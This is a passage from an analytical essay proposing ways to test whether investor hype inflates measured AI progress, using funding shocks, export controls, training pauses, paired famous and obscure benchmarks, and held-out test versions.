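The 2022 rise in interest rates was a useful shock because it had little to do with AI. The sell-off of November 2026 is harder to interpret because investors were worried about limits on data centres, which would slow progress even without a sell-off. Both comparisons involve only a handful of companies, and the groups are connected. Google and Amazon are major investors in Anthropic, so a company that depends on investors may get its money from one that doesn't. Investors also tend to abandon companies they expect to fall behind, which makes a lack of money look more harmful than it is.

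US export controls restrict Chinese developers' access to advanced chips. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. If computing power matters a lot, the controls should have widened that gap. But they began in October 2022, so these figures include no earlier period for comparison. Chinese developers can also rent chips abroad, buy weaker ones, and learn from American research and models, all of which narrow the gap. Even without these problems, the comparison would show only what chips contribute, because the controls did not make Chinese investors less enthusiastic.

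Some AI laboratories paused training in 2026 over safety concerns. This is almost the reverse of a funding shock, since training stopped while funding and publicity continued. But at a pace of 14 ECI points a year, a two-week pause reduces progress by only about half a point, which is far too little to measure. Laboratories can also use the time to analyse data or plan the next run. They also chose when to pause, and if they did so because their newest models were unusually capable, progress and the pauses would have affected each other.

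A pause could still help detect false measurement. If evaluators test an unchanged model before and after the pause, its score should stay the same apart from random error. Any lasting rise must come from something other than the model, such as a better harness, more lenient marking or answers that have appeared on the internet.

### Comparing famous tests with obscure ones

A negative control is an outcome that the suspected cause shouldn't affect. Companies gain little by tuning their models to a benchmark investors have never heard of, so an obscure benchmark can serve as a negative control for a famous one. If scores rise faster on famous benchmarks than on obscure ones of similar difficulty, the difference is a rough estimate of how much publicity adds to the gains.

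WeirdML V2, the one measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration, looks like such a case. But it also limits models to five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent training on those conditions. Epoch AI might also have missed a modest acceleration, because the measure has only about a year of results from before reasoning models. The lack of acceleration would fit either score inflation on the famous tests or real improvement in a narrow range of skills.

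A comparison in the 2025 survey points the other way, because the more advertised of two tests improved less. Anthropic often puts SWE-bench Verified first when it announces a model, whereas some forecasters expected companies to be reluctant to publicise high scores on Cybench, which might alarm people about cyberattacks. From the figures given to forecasters to the end of 2025, SWE-bench Verified rose by 1.2 units and Cybench by 2.1, measured in log-odds because percentages are hard to compare at different levels. However, faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified held its scores back, and one pair of tests can't establish a pattern.

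Rising scores can also make a test famous. If companies advertise the tests on which their models improve fastest, famous tests will show faster progress even if nobody tunes a model to them. Researchers can avoid this by pairing tests on the day they are published, before anyone knows which will become popular. They could also follow a test that suddenly becomes famous and see whether its scores then speed up relative to its partner's.

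Researchers have plenty of obscure benchmarks to choose from. Bogaart and colleagues reported in July 2026 that Epoch AI had added 22 benchmarks to its collection in about a month, on subjects including cybersecurity, forecasting and physics. Seven of the latest additions also count towards the ECI, so they may not stay obscure. The index keeps changing, so a researcher would have to use the same version throughout.

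Chen and colleagues' paper shows how a negative control can weaken a result. They repeated their analysis with variables that have little to do with technology: consumer confidence, expected stock market volatility and industrial production. Subtracting the effect of each of these also left no sign of a bubble in the AI rally, so the original result can't show that technology explains AI share prices.

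### A feasible study

Researchers could combine these methods in one study, and Wang and Chen provide a partial template. They propose a model for predicting falls in AI share prices from news volume, search interest, flows into investment funds and companies' finances. A study of capability could use many of the same predictors to predict capability scores instead.

The study would need about 20 pairs of benchmarks, one widely advertised and one obscure, matched by subject, format and initial scores. For every benchmark, the researchers would write a held-out version of equal difficulty, as Zhang and colleagues did for school arithmetic. An independent group would then run each major model on both versions in the same harness. Let the gap be the log-odds of success on the public version minus the log-odds on the held-out one. The first equation is

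gap = benchmark constant + date constant + β × publicity + error

where publicity is the number of company announcements that mentioned the benchmark in the previous six months. The benchmark constant allows for small differences in difficulty between the two versions, and the date constant for anything that affects all tests at once. If β is positive, models do better on the public questions than they should when a test gets more attention.

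The second equation looks for progress that money has bought:

yearly gain on held-out tests = company constant + date constant + λ × earlier growth in funding + error

The researchers would have to choose the delay, for example two years, before seeing the scores. They should not control for computing power, because that is what the money buys.

To measure misreading of test results, researchers would have two reviewers who don't know the state of the market read a random sample of news articles and company announcements. The reviewers would mark each claim that goes beyond the test result it cites, such as a statement that a model with a two-hour horizon can work alone for two hours. The researchers would then compare the share of exaggerated claims in months of high and low sentiment.

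| Hypothesis | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Hype falsifies the measurements | The gap does not grow over time or with publicity, and the margin of error rules out inflation of more than a tenth of the yearly gain |
| Hype pays for real progress | Companies whose funding fell sharply keep pace with the others on held-out tests for three years |
| Hype affects how people read the scores | Exaggerated claims are equally common when sentiment is high and when it is low |
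| Hype has no effect | Any of the three effects is clearly present |

Twenty pairs would be enough to find large distortions. If the difference between a famous test and its partner typically varies by 10 percentage points from pair to pair, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 6.6 points. With 80 pairs, it would have the same chance of detecting a difference of about 3 points. The study would be less sensitive if errors affected many pairs at once, for example because the same developers built all the models.

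The date constants are the study's main weakness. They would absorb the effect of an AI boom that raised every company's funding and every test's scores at the same time, so the study can detect only hype that affects some companies or tests more than others. Removing them would bring back the problem of two series that rise together.

Writing the held-out questions and grading the claims might take a year or so. For the funding question, there are perhaps half a dozen leading developers to compare. Because investment takes time to produce results, the effects of the November 2026 sell-off might not be clear until 2029.
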